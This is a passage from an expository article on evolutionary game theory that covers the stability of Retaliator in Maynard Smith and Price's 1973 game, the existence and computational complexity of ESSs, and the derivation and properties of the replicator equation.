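| Neutrally stable | q·Ap ≤ p·Ap; if they are equal, p·Aq ≥ q·Aq | Retaliator in the 1973 table |
| Nash | q·Ap ≤ p·Ap | choosing a side of the road by tossing a coin |

Each example below the top row does not satisfy the concept one row up. The Hawk-Dove mixture is not strict, because every strategy does equally well against it. The coin-toss example comes from a game in which two drivers each get 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. Every strategy earns ½ against someone who tosses a coin, so tossing a coin is a Nash equilibrium. But mutants who always drive on the left earn 1 against each other, while a coin-tosser still earns ½ against them,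 so a few such mutants would spread. Like Retaliator, the equal mixture in Rock-Paper-Scissors is neutrally stable but not an ESS.

### Retaliator and the 1973 table

Retaliator is neutrally stable, but it is not an ESS by Maynard Smith and Price's own exact definition, although they call it one despite its tie with Mouse. Retaliator and Mouse both earn 29.0 against a Retaliator, and all the other strategies earn less. Because of the tie, the stability condition applies, and it requires Retaliator to earn more than Mouse against a Mouse. Both earn 29.0 there too.

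Because of the tie, the share of Mice can drift upwards unchecked. Prober-Retaliators can invade once Mice exceed about 7%. Against a mixture of Mice and Retaliators, Bullies do better than both when Mice exceed 25%, and Hawks do so when Mice exceed 48%. Using their simplified version of the game, Schuster and colleagues describe how a population might drift past such a critical point, be invaded by other types, and eventually return to Retaliators, after which the cycle could start again.

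Small numbers of other types would break the tie between Retaliator and Mouse, and which of the two did better would depend on the types present. Retaliator earns 37.6 more than Mouse against a Bully and 5.9 more against a Prober-Retaliator, but 41.8 less against a Hawk. If mutation kept all three at the same low frequency, Retaliator would do slightly better. Maynard Smith and Price expected other types to keep appearing in small numbers, so their biological conclusion could still hold even though the formal one fails. It would then depend on the mutation rates, which the model does not specify.

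J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves raised a different objection in 1975. As Maynard Smith and Parker report it, they pointed out that the same five strategies allow another ESS, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. The published table bears this out. Hawk and Bully earn the same when the opponent is a Hawk with probability h and

−19.5h + 74.6(1 − h) = 4.9h + 41.5(1 − h),

which gives h ≈ 0.58. Both then earn 20.4. Mouse earns 19.5 against this mixture, Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and Retaliator 11.4, so none of them can invade. The mixture is also stable against changes in its own proportions, because Bully does better than Hawk against a Hawk and Hawk does better than Bully against a Bully. No other strategy, pure or mixed, meets both conditions in this table. Its only ESS is therefore a population in which the animals attack without provocation, the opposite of the restraint that the model was meant to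 explain.

Maynard Smith and Parker accepted the second ESS but continued to treat Retaliator as one too, without mentioning the tie. They saw this as an example of how the same conditions can lead to two different stable patterns of behaviour, depending on how the ancestral species behaved. They compared it to ostriches, antelopes and kangaroos, which evolved different ways of moving fast over open plains. The comparison is reasonable if something breaks the tie in Retaliator's favour.

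The same tie occurs in games other than the simulated one. *Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes* adds to the Hawk-Dove game a Retaliator that fights Hawks and shares with everyone else. A Retaliator behaves exactly like a Dove unless it meets a Hawk, so the two tie when no Hawks are present. The ESS is the usual mixture of Hawks and Doves. With V = 2 and C = 4, a Retaliator earns 0 against that mixture, whereas Hawks and Doves earn ½.

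Later work also gives retaliation a smaller role in explaining limited fighting. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, conclude that the crucial factor in how hard animals fight is how much a loser can still expect to reproduce. For example, newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, even though they are probably related, because at most one of them can inherit the colony.

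Whether a strategy is an ESS also depends on which other strategies are available. If the 1973 game had only Hawks and Mice, a mix of 57% Hawks and 43% Mice would be an ESS, with an average payoff of 23.6. A Bully in that population would earn 37.4, so it could invade. Maynard Smith and Parker stress that one can show that a strategy is an ESS only against a specified set of alternatives.

### Games with one ESS, several or none

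In games with two pure strategies, an ESS almost always exists. Let the payoff matrix have rows (a, b) and (c, d). If a > c, the first strategy is a strict equilibrium, and if d > b, the second is. If a < c and d < b, each strategy does better against the other than the other does against itself, as in Hawk-Dove. The ESS is then a mixture that gives the first strategy probability

(b − d)/(b − d + c − a).

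If a = c and b > d, both strategies earn the same payoff against the first, but the first earns more against the second, so the first is an ESS. By the same reasoning, the second is an ESS if d = b and c > a. The only case with no ESS is a = c and b = d, where a player's choice doesn't affect its payoff.

With three strategies there may be no ESS. The mathematician John Haigh gave an example in an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper:

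| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **2** | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **3** | 1 | 4 | 3 |

No pure strategy is a best reply to itself, because 2 does better against 1, 3 does better against 2, and 1 does better against 3. Mixtures of only two strategies also fail. For a mixture of 1 and 2 to be an equilibrium, both would have to earn the same against it. If it plays 1 with probability s, they earn 1 + 3s and 3 + 2s, which are equal only at s = 2, an impossible probability. The other two pairs fail in a similar way. That leaves mixtures of all three, and the payoffs are equal only for

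p = (11/37, 17/37, 9/37),

against which each strategy earns 106/37, or about 2.86. This is the game's only symmetric Nash equilibrium. Against strategy 3, however, p earns 82/37, or about 2.22, while strategy 3 earns 3. It therefore fails the stability condition, and it is not even neutrally stable.

Haigh did not find the matrix by trial and error. At an equilibrium p that uses every pure strategy, all strategies tie against p, and the stability condition reduces to

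(p − q)·A(p − q) < 0 for every q other than p.

He looked for a matrix in which this expression is positive instead and no pure strategy is a best reply to itself. In his example, the expression equals v² + w², where u, v and w are the differences between p and q in the three probabilities. This is positive for every mutant, so every mutant does better against itself than p does against it.

Maynard Smith reported that a simulated population playing a game without an ESS cycled and never reached an equilibrium. He added that every game he and a colleague had so far devised to represent a real biological process had an ESS.

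A game can also have several ESSs. In the driving game, always choosing left and always choosing right are both ESSs. But the support of one ESS cannot contain the support of another, a result that Cressman and Apaloo attribute to D. T. Bishop and Chris Cannings. To see why, suppose p is an ESS and q is a different strategy that uses only pure strategies in p's support. Every pure strategy in that support earns the same payoff against p, so q does as well against p as p itself does. The stability condition then gives p·Aq > q·Aq, so q is not a best reply to itself and cannot be an ESS. A game therefore has at most one ESS for each support, and an ESS that uses every pure strategy is the only one.

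### How hard it is to find one

Haigh's method goes through the possible supports one at a time. Their number grows from seven with three pure strategies to more than a billion with thirty. Computer scientists have therefore asked whether a method exists whose running time grows only as a power of the number of strategies, the usual standard for an efficient algorithm.

Even recognising an ESS appears to be hard. We can test whether p is a Nash equilibrium by comparing the payoffs of the pure strategies against it, but the stability condition covers every mixture of the best replies to p. If p uses all of these replies, the test is still easy, because it reduces to a standard calculation on the payoff matrix. The difficulty comes from best replies that p does not use, because a mutant can raise their probability above zero but cannot lower it. Noam Nisan showed that recognising an ESS is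 *coNP-hard*, as did Kousha Etessami and Andreas Lochbihler. This means that an efficient method would also solve every problem in which a "no" answer has a short proof that is easy to check, and most computer scientists think that no such method exists. *On the computational complexity of evolution (2015)* shows that the task remains as hard when both players always receive the same payoff.

Deciding whether a game has any ESS is harder still. It requires determining whether there is a strategy p that resists every mutant q. Earlier papers had only narrowed down the problem's difficulty. Conitzer (2018), in *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, settled it by proving that the problem is as hard as any in Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems with this "is there one such that for all" structure.

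The proof turns a problem about networks into a game. The problem is whether one can choose one group of points from each of several collections so that the chosen groups contain no *clique* (a set of points all linked to one another) of a given size. Each choice of groups corresponds to a candidate ESS, and each point to a pure strategy that an invader could use. Each of these strategies earns something against the strategies of linked points and nothing against itself or the strategies of unlinked points. An invader does well enough against itself to succeed only if it can spread its probability over a large enough clique. The game therefore has an ESS exactly when some choice of groups contains no such clique.

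*Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Blanc and Hansen, 2022) gives related results for games with more than two players, using complexity classes that involve real numbers.

Conitzer finds the result somewhat ironic, because people often take evolutionary game theory to show how a simple process could reach equilibrium, yet its central concept is harder to compute than Nash equilibrium. But the result concerns the worst case. He notes that games in practice may have extra structure that makes their ESSs easy to find, and the small games in the biological literature pose no difficulty.

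### A stable strategy or a stable mixture of types

A population whose members all play a mixed ESS has the same average behaviour as a population of pure types in the same proportions. Biologists call the population of pure types an *evolutionarily stable state* if selection restores its composition after a small disturbance.

The difference becomes visible when both forms occur together. Suppose that V = 2 and C = 4, and that a population contains Hawks, Doves and Coin-tossers, which choose between Hawk and Dove with a fair coin. Offspring inherit their parent's type. The frequency of Hawk behaviour is the share of Hawks plus half the share of Coin-tossers. When it is ½, all three types earn the same, whatever the share of Coin-tossers. If it rises above ½, Hawks do worst and Doves best, which pushes it back towards ½. Selection therefore keeps the frequency of Hawk behaviour near ½, while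 the mix of types that produces it changes by drift.

In this three-type game, Coin-tosser is no longer an ESS, because a mixture of equal numbers of Hawks and Doves ties with it in every respect. Bernhard Thomas introduced the *evolutionarily stable set*, or ES set, for such cases in 1985. It is a closed set of symmetric Nash equilibria in which each member p satisfies p·Ax ≥ x·Ax for all x near p, with equality only if x also belongs to the set. Each member would be an ESS if the others did not exist. Here the ES set consists of all populations with equal numbers of Hawks and Doves, whatever the share of Coin-tossers. For any p in the set, p·Ax − x·Ax equals 2(½ − k)², where k is the frequency of Hawk behaviour in x, so the difference is zero only when x is also in the set.

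Retaliators and Mice in the 1973 table do not form an ES set. All mixtures of the two earn the same payoff against one another, but only those with at most about 7% Mice are equilibria. With slightly more Mice than that, Prober-Retaliators can invade. Drift can therefore carry the population past this limit, which cannot happen in the game with Coin-tossers.

The populations that can arise depend on how strategies are inherited, and Maynard Smith and Parker distinguish three cases. If every strategy, pure or mixed, breeds true, the two ESS conditions are necessary and sufficient for stability. If reproduction is sexual, genes recombine and no general result holds. Some genetic systems cannot produce the required mixture, and their simulations suggested that the population then comes as close to the ESS as its genetics allow. If only pure strategies breed true, a mixed ESS can exist only as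 a mixture of individuals playing different pure strategies. Taylor and Jonker's replicator dynamic describes how the share of the population playing each strategy changes.

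## The replicator dynamic and its assumptions

Taylor and Jonker started from a population in which every animal uses one pure strategy all its life and passes it on to its offspring. Let nᵢ be the number of animals that use strategy i and N the size of the whole population, so that strategy i has the share xᵢ = nᵢ/N. They chose the simplest law of growth, in which each type grows or shrinks exponentially at its own rate rᵢ per head:

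ṅᵢ = rᵢnᵢ.

A dot over a quantity stands for its rate of change. The whole population then grows at the average rate r̄ = Σᵢ xᵢrᵢ. Since xᵢ is nᵢ divided by N, its growth rate is that of nᵢ minus that of N, which gives

ẋᵢ = xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

The game enters at the last step, where payoffs take the place of growth rates. With random pairing, strategy i earns (Ax)ᵢ and the population averages x·Ax, so

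ẋᵢ = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax].

This is the *replicator equation*. If a strategy's payoff is 0.1 above the average, its share grows by about a tenth of its current size per unit of time, whether the strategy is rare or common. The size of the population no longer appears in the equation. A type's share can rise while its numbers fall, if the other types decline faster.

Sigmund (1984) explains in *A Survey of Replicator Equations* that he and Peter Schuster named the equation only later, in 1983, borrowing the word "replicator" from Richard Dawkins. Dawkins had used it for anything that gives rise to copies of itself and whose properties affect how many copies there are. Friedman (1991), in *Evolutionary Games in Economics*, instead calls the equation the Malthusian dynamic, after Thomas Malthus's law of population growth.

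If generations are separate, as in insects that breed once and die, the population changes in steps. Each animal of type i contributes 1 + rᵢ animals to the next generation, where rᵢ = −1 means that it dies without offspring. The new share is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ[1 + (Ax)ᵢ]/[1 + x·Ax].

With discrete generations, the result depends on baseline fitness, the number of offspring an animal would leave without any contests, although this baseline cancels out of the continuous equation. In a Hawk-Dove game with V = 2, C = 4 and 10% Hawks, a Hawk earns 1.7 on average and a Dove 0.9. If the baseline is five offspring, a Hawk leaves 6.7 and a Dove 5.9, and the share of Hawks rises to 11.2% in one generation. If the baseline is one, the share rises to 13.6%. A larger baseline makes the change in each generation smaller, so the population follows the continuous path more closely.

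### The path of a Hawk-Dove population

With two strategies, a single equation is enough, because the second share is whatever the first leaves over. Let x be the share of Hawks. A Hawk's payoff exceeds the average by (1 − x) times its lead over a Dove, and that lead is (V − Cx)/2. The replicator equation becomes

ẋ = x(1 − x)(V − Cx)/2.

In any mixed population the first two factors are positive, so the sign of V − Cx determines whether the share of Hawks rises or falls. If V is less than C, the share approaches V/C from any mixed start, rising when it is below V/C and falling when it is above. If V is at least as large as C, the share approaches 1 from any mixed start.

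With V = 2 and C = 4 the equation has an exact solution. The product y = x(1 − x) then obeys ẏ = y(1 − 4y), the familiar S-shaped law of growth towards a ceiling, here ¼. Starting from 1% Hawks, the population passes these points:

| Share of Hawks | Time |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 2.6 |
| 25% | 4.3 |
| 40% | 6.4 |
| 49% | 11.0 |

When the share of Hawks is close to ½, its remaining distance from ½ halves every 1.4 units of time, so it never quite reaches ½. If the population starts at 99% Hawks, the share falls toward ½ on the same schedule.

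### General properties

The changes in the shares add up to zero, so the shares always add up to 1. Because xᵢ is a factor in its own rate of change, a strategy with no users never gains any. A strategy with some users keeps some at every finite time, though its share may shrink towards zero. A population that starts on an edge of the triangle of states therefore stays on that edge, and one that starts in the interior can approach an edge but never reach it.

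Adding a constant c to every entry in column j of the payoff matrix has no effect on the dynamic. Every strategy then earns cxⱼ more, and so does the population on average, so the differences do not change. With V = 2 and C = 4, adding 1 to the first column of the Hawk-Dove matrix and subtracting 1 from the second gives

| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0 | 1 |
| **Dove** | 1 | 0 |

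which is easier to read: each type does well against the other. The path of the population is the same, but its average payoff is not, so the simplified matrix is no guide to how well the animals are doing.

Another useful fact concerns the ratio of two shares. It grows at a rate equal to the difference between the two payoffs:

(xᵢ/xⱼ)˙ = (xᵢ/xⱼ)[(Ax)ᵢ − (Ax)ⱼ].

Suppose strategy j *strictly dominates* strategy i, meaning that j earns more than i in every population state. The payoff advantage of j is then always at least some d > 0, so xᵢ/xⱼ shrinks at least as fast as e^(−dt), and i dies out if j was present at the start. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the same happens to strategies dominated by a mixture and to strategies that become dominated only after others are eliminated, so selection removes the strategies that rational players would rule out.

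The replicator dynamic can make everyone worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b, and a defector does nothing. Defectors always earn c more than cooperators, so their share x obeys ẋ = cx(1 − x) and approaches 1, while the average payoff falls from b − c to 0. Subtracting b − c from the column for cooperators does not change the dynamic, and it leaves a matrix with zeros on the main diagonal and c and −c off it. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore has the same dynamic as a symmetric zero-sum game, although its own payoffs are not zero-sum.

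### Rest points and Nash equilibria

A state is a rest point of the replicator equation if all strategies in use earn the same. For a symmetric Nash equilibrium, strategies not in use must also earn no more than this. The connection between the two has four parts, which game theorists call the *folk theorem* of evolutionary game theory, since it was common knowledge before anyone collected it:

- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
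- Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
- If a population that starts with every strategy present converges to a state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.
- Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

The first part holds because every strategy used at equilibrium must be a best reply, so all strategies in use earn the same payoff. The second part holds because a strict equilibrium is pure, and every other strategy earns strictly less against it. By continuity, the other strategies also earn less in any population close enough to the equilibrium, so the equilibrium strategy's share rises towards one.

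The same argument proves the last two. If a rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, some absent strategy would earn more than the average there and in nearby populations. While the population stays nearby, any small share of that strategy grows exponentially. The population therefore cannot stay near the rest point or converge to it if the strategy is present at all.

Hofbauer and Sigmund note that none of the four converses holds. A population of Doves is a rest point of the Hawk-Dove game but not an equilibrium, since a Hawk would do better. The mixture with a share V/C of Hawks is asymptotically stable, as every evolutionarily stable strategy is, but it is not a strict equilibrium. Another game provides counterexamples to the other two converses. Both players get 1 if they both choose option B, and 0 otherwise. Every option earns 0 against A, so A is a best reply to itself and a population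 of A-players is at a Nash equilibrium. But B earns more than A whenever any B-players are present, so a few of them are enough to take over, and no population that contains them converges to A.

The third part of the theorem requires every strategy to be present at the start. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population made up entirely of cooperators never changes, because it contains no defectors, but it is not at a Nash equilibrium. The theorem also does not guarantee that a population converges.

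### One equation in several sciences

Taylor and Jonker brought the equation into the study of animal behaviour, but it already existed in population genetics. There, xᵢ is the frequency of an *allele*, or version of a gene, and aᵢⱼ is the probability that an animal with alleles i and j survives to adulthood. If mating is random, allele i's frequency in the next generation is xᵢ(Ax)ᵢ/x·Ax, which is the discrete equation again. According to Sigmund, the continuous form has been known since the 1930s. The genetic case is special in that aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ, because it makes no difference which parent supplied which allele. Two alleles in the same animal therefore receive the same payoff, and selection raises the average payoff, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

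Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster reached the equation in the 1970s while studying the chemistry of how life began. They imagined self-copying molecules such as RNA in a reactor whose outflow keeps the total concentration constant. The outflow has the same role as the average payoff. If each kind of molecule copies itself independently, only the fastest survives and the information in the others is lost. Eigen and Schuster therefore studied the *hypercycle*, a ring in which each molecule helps the next one to copy itself. The concentrations settle at a mixture when there are two, three or four kinds of molecule, but with five or more this mixture is unstable, and in simulations the concentrations keep oscillating. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, credit a group of Soviet scientists, including V. A. Ratner and Yu.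 M. Svirezhev, with studying such systems independently.

The link with ecology is an exact translation, which Josef Hofbauer found in 1981. The standard model of interacting species, the *Lotka-Volterra equation*, gives each species a growth rate that depends linearly on the densities of all of them. Take a game with n strategies and let yᵢ = xᵢ/xₙ, the number of i-players per player of the last strategy. By the rule for ratios, and after a change of speed that leaves the paths as they are,

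ẏᵢ = yᵢ(rᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼyⱼ), with rᵢ = aᵢₙ − aₙₙ and cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − aₙⱼ,

where the sum runs over the first n − 1 strategies. This is the Lotka-Volterra equation for n − 1 species. In Hawk-Dove it has one species, the number of Hawks per Dove, which grows like a population in a limited habitat until it reaches V/(C − V).

Taylor and Jonker argued that one of their games with three strategies must have a stable limit cycle, an isolated loop that nearby paths approach. The translation shows that they were mistaken, because a game with three strategies corresponds to a Lotka-Volterra equation for two species, which has no isolated loops.

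### Imitation and learning

In economic and social applications nobody inherits a strategy, so the equation needs another justification. Suppose people occasionally compare their strategy with that of a randomly chosen other person. If the other strategy has a higher payoff, they adopt it with a probability proportional to the difference. People who use i meet people who use j at a rate proportional to xᵢxⱼ, and the net flow from j to i is xᵢxⱼ times the amount by which i's payoff exceeds j's. Summing over all j gives xᵢ times the amount by which i's payoff exceeds the average, which is the replicator equation. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, attribute this imitation rule to Dirk Helbing.

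If people always switch when the other strategy has a higher payoff, however small the difference, a strategy grows when its payoff is above the median instead of the mean. Suppose 60% of a population earn 0, 30% earn 1 and 10% earn 10. The strategy that earns 1 grows under this rule, because 60% of the population earn less and only 10% earn more, but it shrinks under the replicator equation, because the average is 1.3. Hofbauer and Sigmund add that under almost any rule in which the probability of switching is not proportional to the difference in payoffs, a strictly dominated strategy survives in some games.

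Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, cite experiments in which imitation accounts for about 62% of people's strategic choices. They also object that people often see what others do but not what those others earn. *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* (Benaïm and Weibull, 2003) describes a model that avoids this second problem. People compare their own payoff with a personal standard and, if dissatisfied, copy someone at random, so they abandon poor strategies more often than good ones without knowing anyone else's payoff. When these standards are spread evenly over a fixed range of payoffs, the result is again the replicator equation, up to a constant factor in speed. The remaining 38% of choices are harder to explain with any model based on copying.

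Computer scientists arrived at the equation through an algorithm for a single learner. The *multiplicative weights* algorithm keeps a weight for each option and chooses options with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round it multiplies each weight by e^(δu), where u is what the option earned and δ is the step size. In a population that updates its shares in this way,

xᵢ′ = xᵢe^(δ(Ax)ᵢ)/Σⱼ xⱼe^(δ(Ax)ⱼ).

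For small δ, the factor e^(δu) is close to 1 + δu, so the share xᵢ changes by about δxᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax]. With V = 2, C = 4 and δ = 0.1, one step of the algorithm raises the share of Hawks from 10% to 10.74%, compared with 10.72% under the replicator approximation.

When steps are large, the reproductive, imitative and multiplicative-weights versions can behave differently, as Falniowski and Mertikopoulos found in games of the Hawk-Dove type. The reproductive version converges to equilibrium at every step size. For multiplicative weights with V = 2 and C = 4, the equilibrium becomes unstable once δ exceeds 4. At δ = 6, the population ends up alternating between about 7% and 93% Hawks from almost every starting point. If V/C is not exactly ½, large enough steps make multiplicative weights chaotic, and populations that start almost alike repeatedly drift apart and come together again. Large steps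 also make imitation chaotic if V/C lies between about 0.44 and 0.56. If V/C is below ⅓ or above ⅔, imitation converges to equilibrium at every step size for which the model is defined.

Two results on the discrete equation seem to conflict because they concern different versions of it. Sigmund's survey cites a proof by Viktor Losert and Ethan Akin that rules out the usual route to chaos in the reproductive version, which divides a strategy's fitness by the average. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time* (2011) finds chaos with only two strategies, but in a version that adds the change from the continuous equation in one large step. Taylor and Jonker found that, with three strategies, even the reproductive version can overshoot and spiral away from an equilibrium that the continuous equation approaches.

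### Rival dynamics

Friedman argued that economists should not commit to one equation because, while biologists have a single mechanism, natural selection, people learn and imitate in many ways, and the right equation depends on the setting. He showed that two results hold in large classes of dynamics in which fitter strategies gain on less fit ones: Nash equilibria are rest points, and stable rest points are Nash equilibria. Hofbauer and Sigmund extend the whole folk theorem to any imitation dynamic in which strategies with higher payoffs always have higher growth rates. Results about entire paths generalize less well. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), which uses the replicator equation to model political behaviour, states that its long-run results do not automatically carry over even to closely related dynamics.

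The main alternative, the *best-response dynamic*, assumes that people calculate. At each moment, a small fraction of the population reconsiders and switches to a best reply to the current state, so the population moves straight towards that reply. In Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 4, a population with 1% Hawks moves towards all-Hawk until the share of Hawks reaches ½, which takes 0.68 units of time (a unit is the average time between a person's revisions), and then it stops. A strategy that nobody uses can appear if it is a best reply, so a population of Doves does not stay all-Dove. Players need to know the payoffs and the state of the whole population, which is far more than imitation requires. There may also be more than one possible path from the same state. If exactly half of all drivers keep left, both sides are best replies, and the population may stay there for any length of time before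 moving towards either side.

The replicator equation remains the usual first choice, partly because its derivation requires few assumptions. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) repeats Taylor and Jonker's derivation with the capital behind two kinds of trading in place of two kinds of animal. This requires only the assumption that each pool of capital grows at a rate equal to its fitness.

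### Finite populations

Shares can change smoothly only in an infinite population. In a small population, expected payoffs also differ from those in an infinite one, because no animal plays against itself. Suppose i of N animals are Hawks, with V = 2 and C = 4. A Hawk can meet i − 1 other Hawks, while a Dove can meet i. Hawks therefore earn more than Doves until i reaches N/2 + 1, where the payoffs are equal. That is 60% Hawks in a population of 10 and 51% in a population of 100, compared with 50% in an infinite population.

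Chance has a larger effect in smaller populations. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005) studied a population of N individuals in which one individual at a time compares its payoff with another's. It is more likely to copy the other individual when the other's payoff is higher relative to its own. As N grows, the population's random path approaches a solution of the replicator equation, and the average deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They also studied the *Moran process*, in which an individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random member. This process leads to a variant of the replicator equation that Maynard Smith had used, in which the right-hand side is divided by average fitness. Within one population, the two equations have the same paths at different speeds.

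Small deviations add up where selection pushes neither towards an equilibrium nor away from it. Traulsen and his colleagues show this in a game between males and females with the payoffs of Matching Pennies. The replicator equation for two populations predicts closed loops in this game, but in every finite population their copying process drifts outwards on average, towards the loss of one of the types.

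Benaïm and Weibull give the strongest defence of the infinite-population model. For a population of size N, the probability that some strategy's share differs from its deterministic path by more than ε at any time during a fixed period is at most a constant times e^(−ε²cN), where c is positive and does not depend on N. Doubling the population squares the exponential factor, so a factor of 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 10,000. A population that comes close to an asymptotically stable state also stays near it for a time that grows exponentially with N.

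The replicator equation approximates a large finite population only over a period fixed in advance. When people only copy one another, a strategy that disappears by chance never returns, so everyone in a finite population eventually uses the same one. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, Hawks and Doves coexist forever. In a large population, losing one of them takes so long that the difference hardly matters in practice.

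The strongest objection concerns a single mutant entering a population. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues consider a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between players who always defect and players who use *tit-for-tat*. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 per round and mutual defection gives each 1. When only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat gets 30 against itself and 9 against a defector, while a defector gets 14 against tit-for-tat and 10 against another defector. In the replicator equation, tit-for-tat spreads only if its share exceeds 1/17, or about 6%, so a single tit-for-tat mutant cannot spread in an infinite population of defectors.

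In a finite population, a mutant can take over by chance. If the population has N players, a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage takes over with probability 1/N, so selection favours a takeover if the probability is higher than that. Nowak and colleagues show that when the game has only a weak effect on fitness and the population is large, selection favours a takeover exactly when the mutant strategy's threshold share is below one third. Tit-for-tat easily meets this condition. In a ten-round game, selection favours its takeover even in a population of four, though not in a population of three. They conclude that in small populations, being an ESS is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect a strategy from replacement.

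The two approaches agree again as N goes to infinity, because for a fixed strength of selection, the probability that one tit-for-tat player takes over falls to zero. They disagree when the population is moderate in size and selection is weak, since a few chance increases can then carry a mutant past its threshold.

### Random pairing

The payoff (Ax)ᵢ assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet anyone. Suppose instead that in the Prisoner's Dilemma each individual meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. This could happen if relatives live close together. A cooperator's probability of receiving the benefit b is then higher than a defector's by r, so it earns rb − c more on average, and cooperation takes over instead of defection if r is greater than c/b.

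The equation keeps its form in this case, with (Ax)ᵢ replaced by the payoff that strategy i earns in state x. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that a version of the folk theorem still holds. They use the same extension for contests among more than two animals, where payoffs are no longer linear in the shares. The extension does not help when the shares alone do not determine payoffs, for example when animals interact only with their neighbours, so payoffs also depend on where each animal lives.

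### Inheritance and mutation

In sexual species, offspring do not simply copy a parent. If only animals with two different alleles, one from each parent, show the best behaviour, that behaviour can never take over the population, because on average only half the offspring of two such animals have both alleles. The replicator equation nevertheless predicts that it will take over. The equation holds for the alleles themselves if genotypes differ only in survival. Sigmund notes that it generally fails if the number of offspring depends on the combination of parents, and that it also leaves out *recombination*, the reshuffling of genes at different places on the chromosomes.

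Sigmund defends the asexual model on the grounds that models with sexual reproduction keep its essential features in many important examples, and that biologists knew too little about the genetics of behaviour to do more than guess at an explicit genetic mechanism. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, likewise attributes the early success of ESS analysis partly to its often needing no assumptions about the genetic mechanism. Avoiding these assumptions is a good reason to start with the simple model, but it does not show that the model is right.

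Hammerstein (1996), in *Darwinian adaptation, population genetics and the streetcar theory of evolution*, gives a more substantial reply. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar. Genetic constraints may stop it where animals are not behaving optimally, but the stop is temporary because mutant alleles can board as new passengers and set it moving again. The population stays for long only where no mutant can improve on the prevailing behaviour, and that behaviour is then a Nash equilibrium. If this is right, genetics affects the path of evolution more than its endpoint. The reply therefore supports using equilibrium analysis for sexual species, but not the particular path or timing that the replicator equation predicts.

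The objection from genetics does not apply to imitation, where one person can copy another's behaviour whole. Copying errors are possible in both cases, however, and the replicator equation has none. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* adds them to the individual-level process. If users of j turn into users of i at rate qⱼᵢ, the equation gains the term

Σⱼ(xⱼqⱼᵢ − xᵢqᵢⱼ),

the inflow to strategy i minus the outflow from it. Missing strategies now reappear, so a population of Doves is no longer at rest. Rare mutation otherwise changes little where selection is strong. Where strategies tie, as Retaliator and Mouse do in the 1973 game, it can decide which of them becomes common.

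A small inflow of every strategy also yields a proof that a symmetric Nash equilibrium exists. Hofbauer and Sigmund let each of the n strategies arrive at a constant rate ε and reduce all shares in proportion to keep the total at 1:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax − nε] + ε.

On the boundary, where some strategy is missing, the inflow pushes the population into the interior. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees a rest point there, and setting ẋᵢ to zero shows that at this point

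(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax = nε − ε/xᵢ < nε.

At each of these rest points, no strategy earns more than nε above the average payoff. As ε goes to zero, the rest points have at least one limit point, where no strategy earns more than the average. This limit point is a Nash equilibrium.

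## When evolutionary stability and dynamic stability disagree

Taylor and Jonker asked whether a game's ESSs are the same as the asymptotically stable rest points of their equation. They are the same in games with two pure strategies. In games with three or more, every ESS is still asymptotically stable, but a rest point can be asymptotically stable without being an ESS.

### Every ESS is asymptotically stable

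The usual proof comes from the 1979 note by Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund. Let p be an ESS, and multiply the population's shares together after raising each to the power that p assigns to it:

P(x) = x₁^(p₁) · x₂^(p₂) · … · xₙ^(pₙ).

Strategies that p does not use drop out of the product. In Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 4, where p = (½, ½), P is the square root of h(1 − h). P equals 0.30 when Hawks are 10% of the population, 0.43 when they are 25%, and 0.50 at the equilibrium.

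P has its maximum at p and nowhere else. This follows from the fact that ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only when z = 1. Summing over the strategies that p uses,

ln P(x) − ln P(p) = Σ pᵢ ln(xᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ (xᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ 0,

and both inequalities are equalities only if x = p. Along a path of the replicator equation, ln P changes at the rate

Σ pᵢẋᵢ/xᵢ = Σ pᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax] = p·Ax − x·Ax.

An ESS is locally superior, so this rate is positive at every state near p except p itself. A population that starts close enough to p therefore converges to p. It cannot move far away, because P would have to fall, and it cannot settle anywhere else nearby, because P is still rising there.

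A *Lyapunov function* is a quantity that always rises (or always falls) along paths. Since the growth rate of P equals the difference in the definition of local superiority, the converse also holds, so p is an ESS if and only if P rises along all nearby paths.

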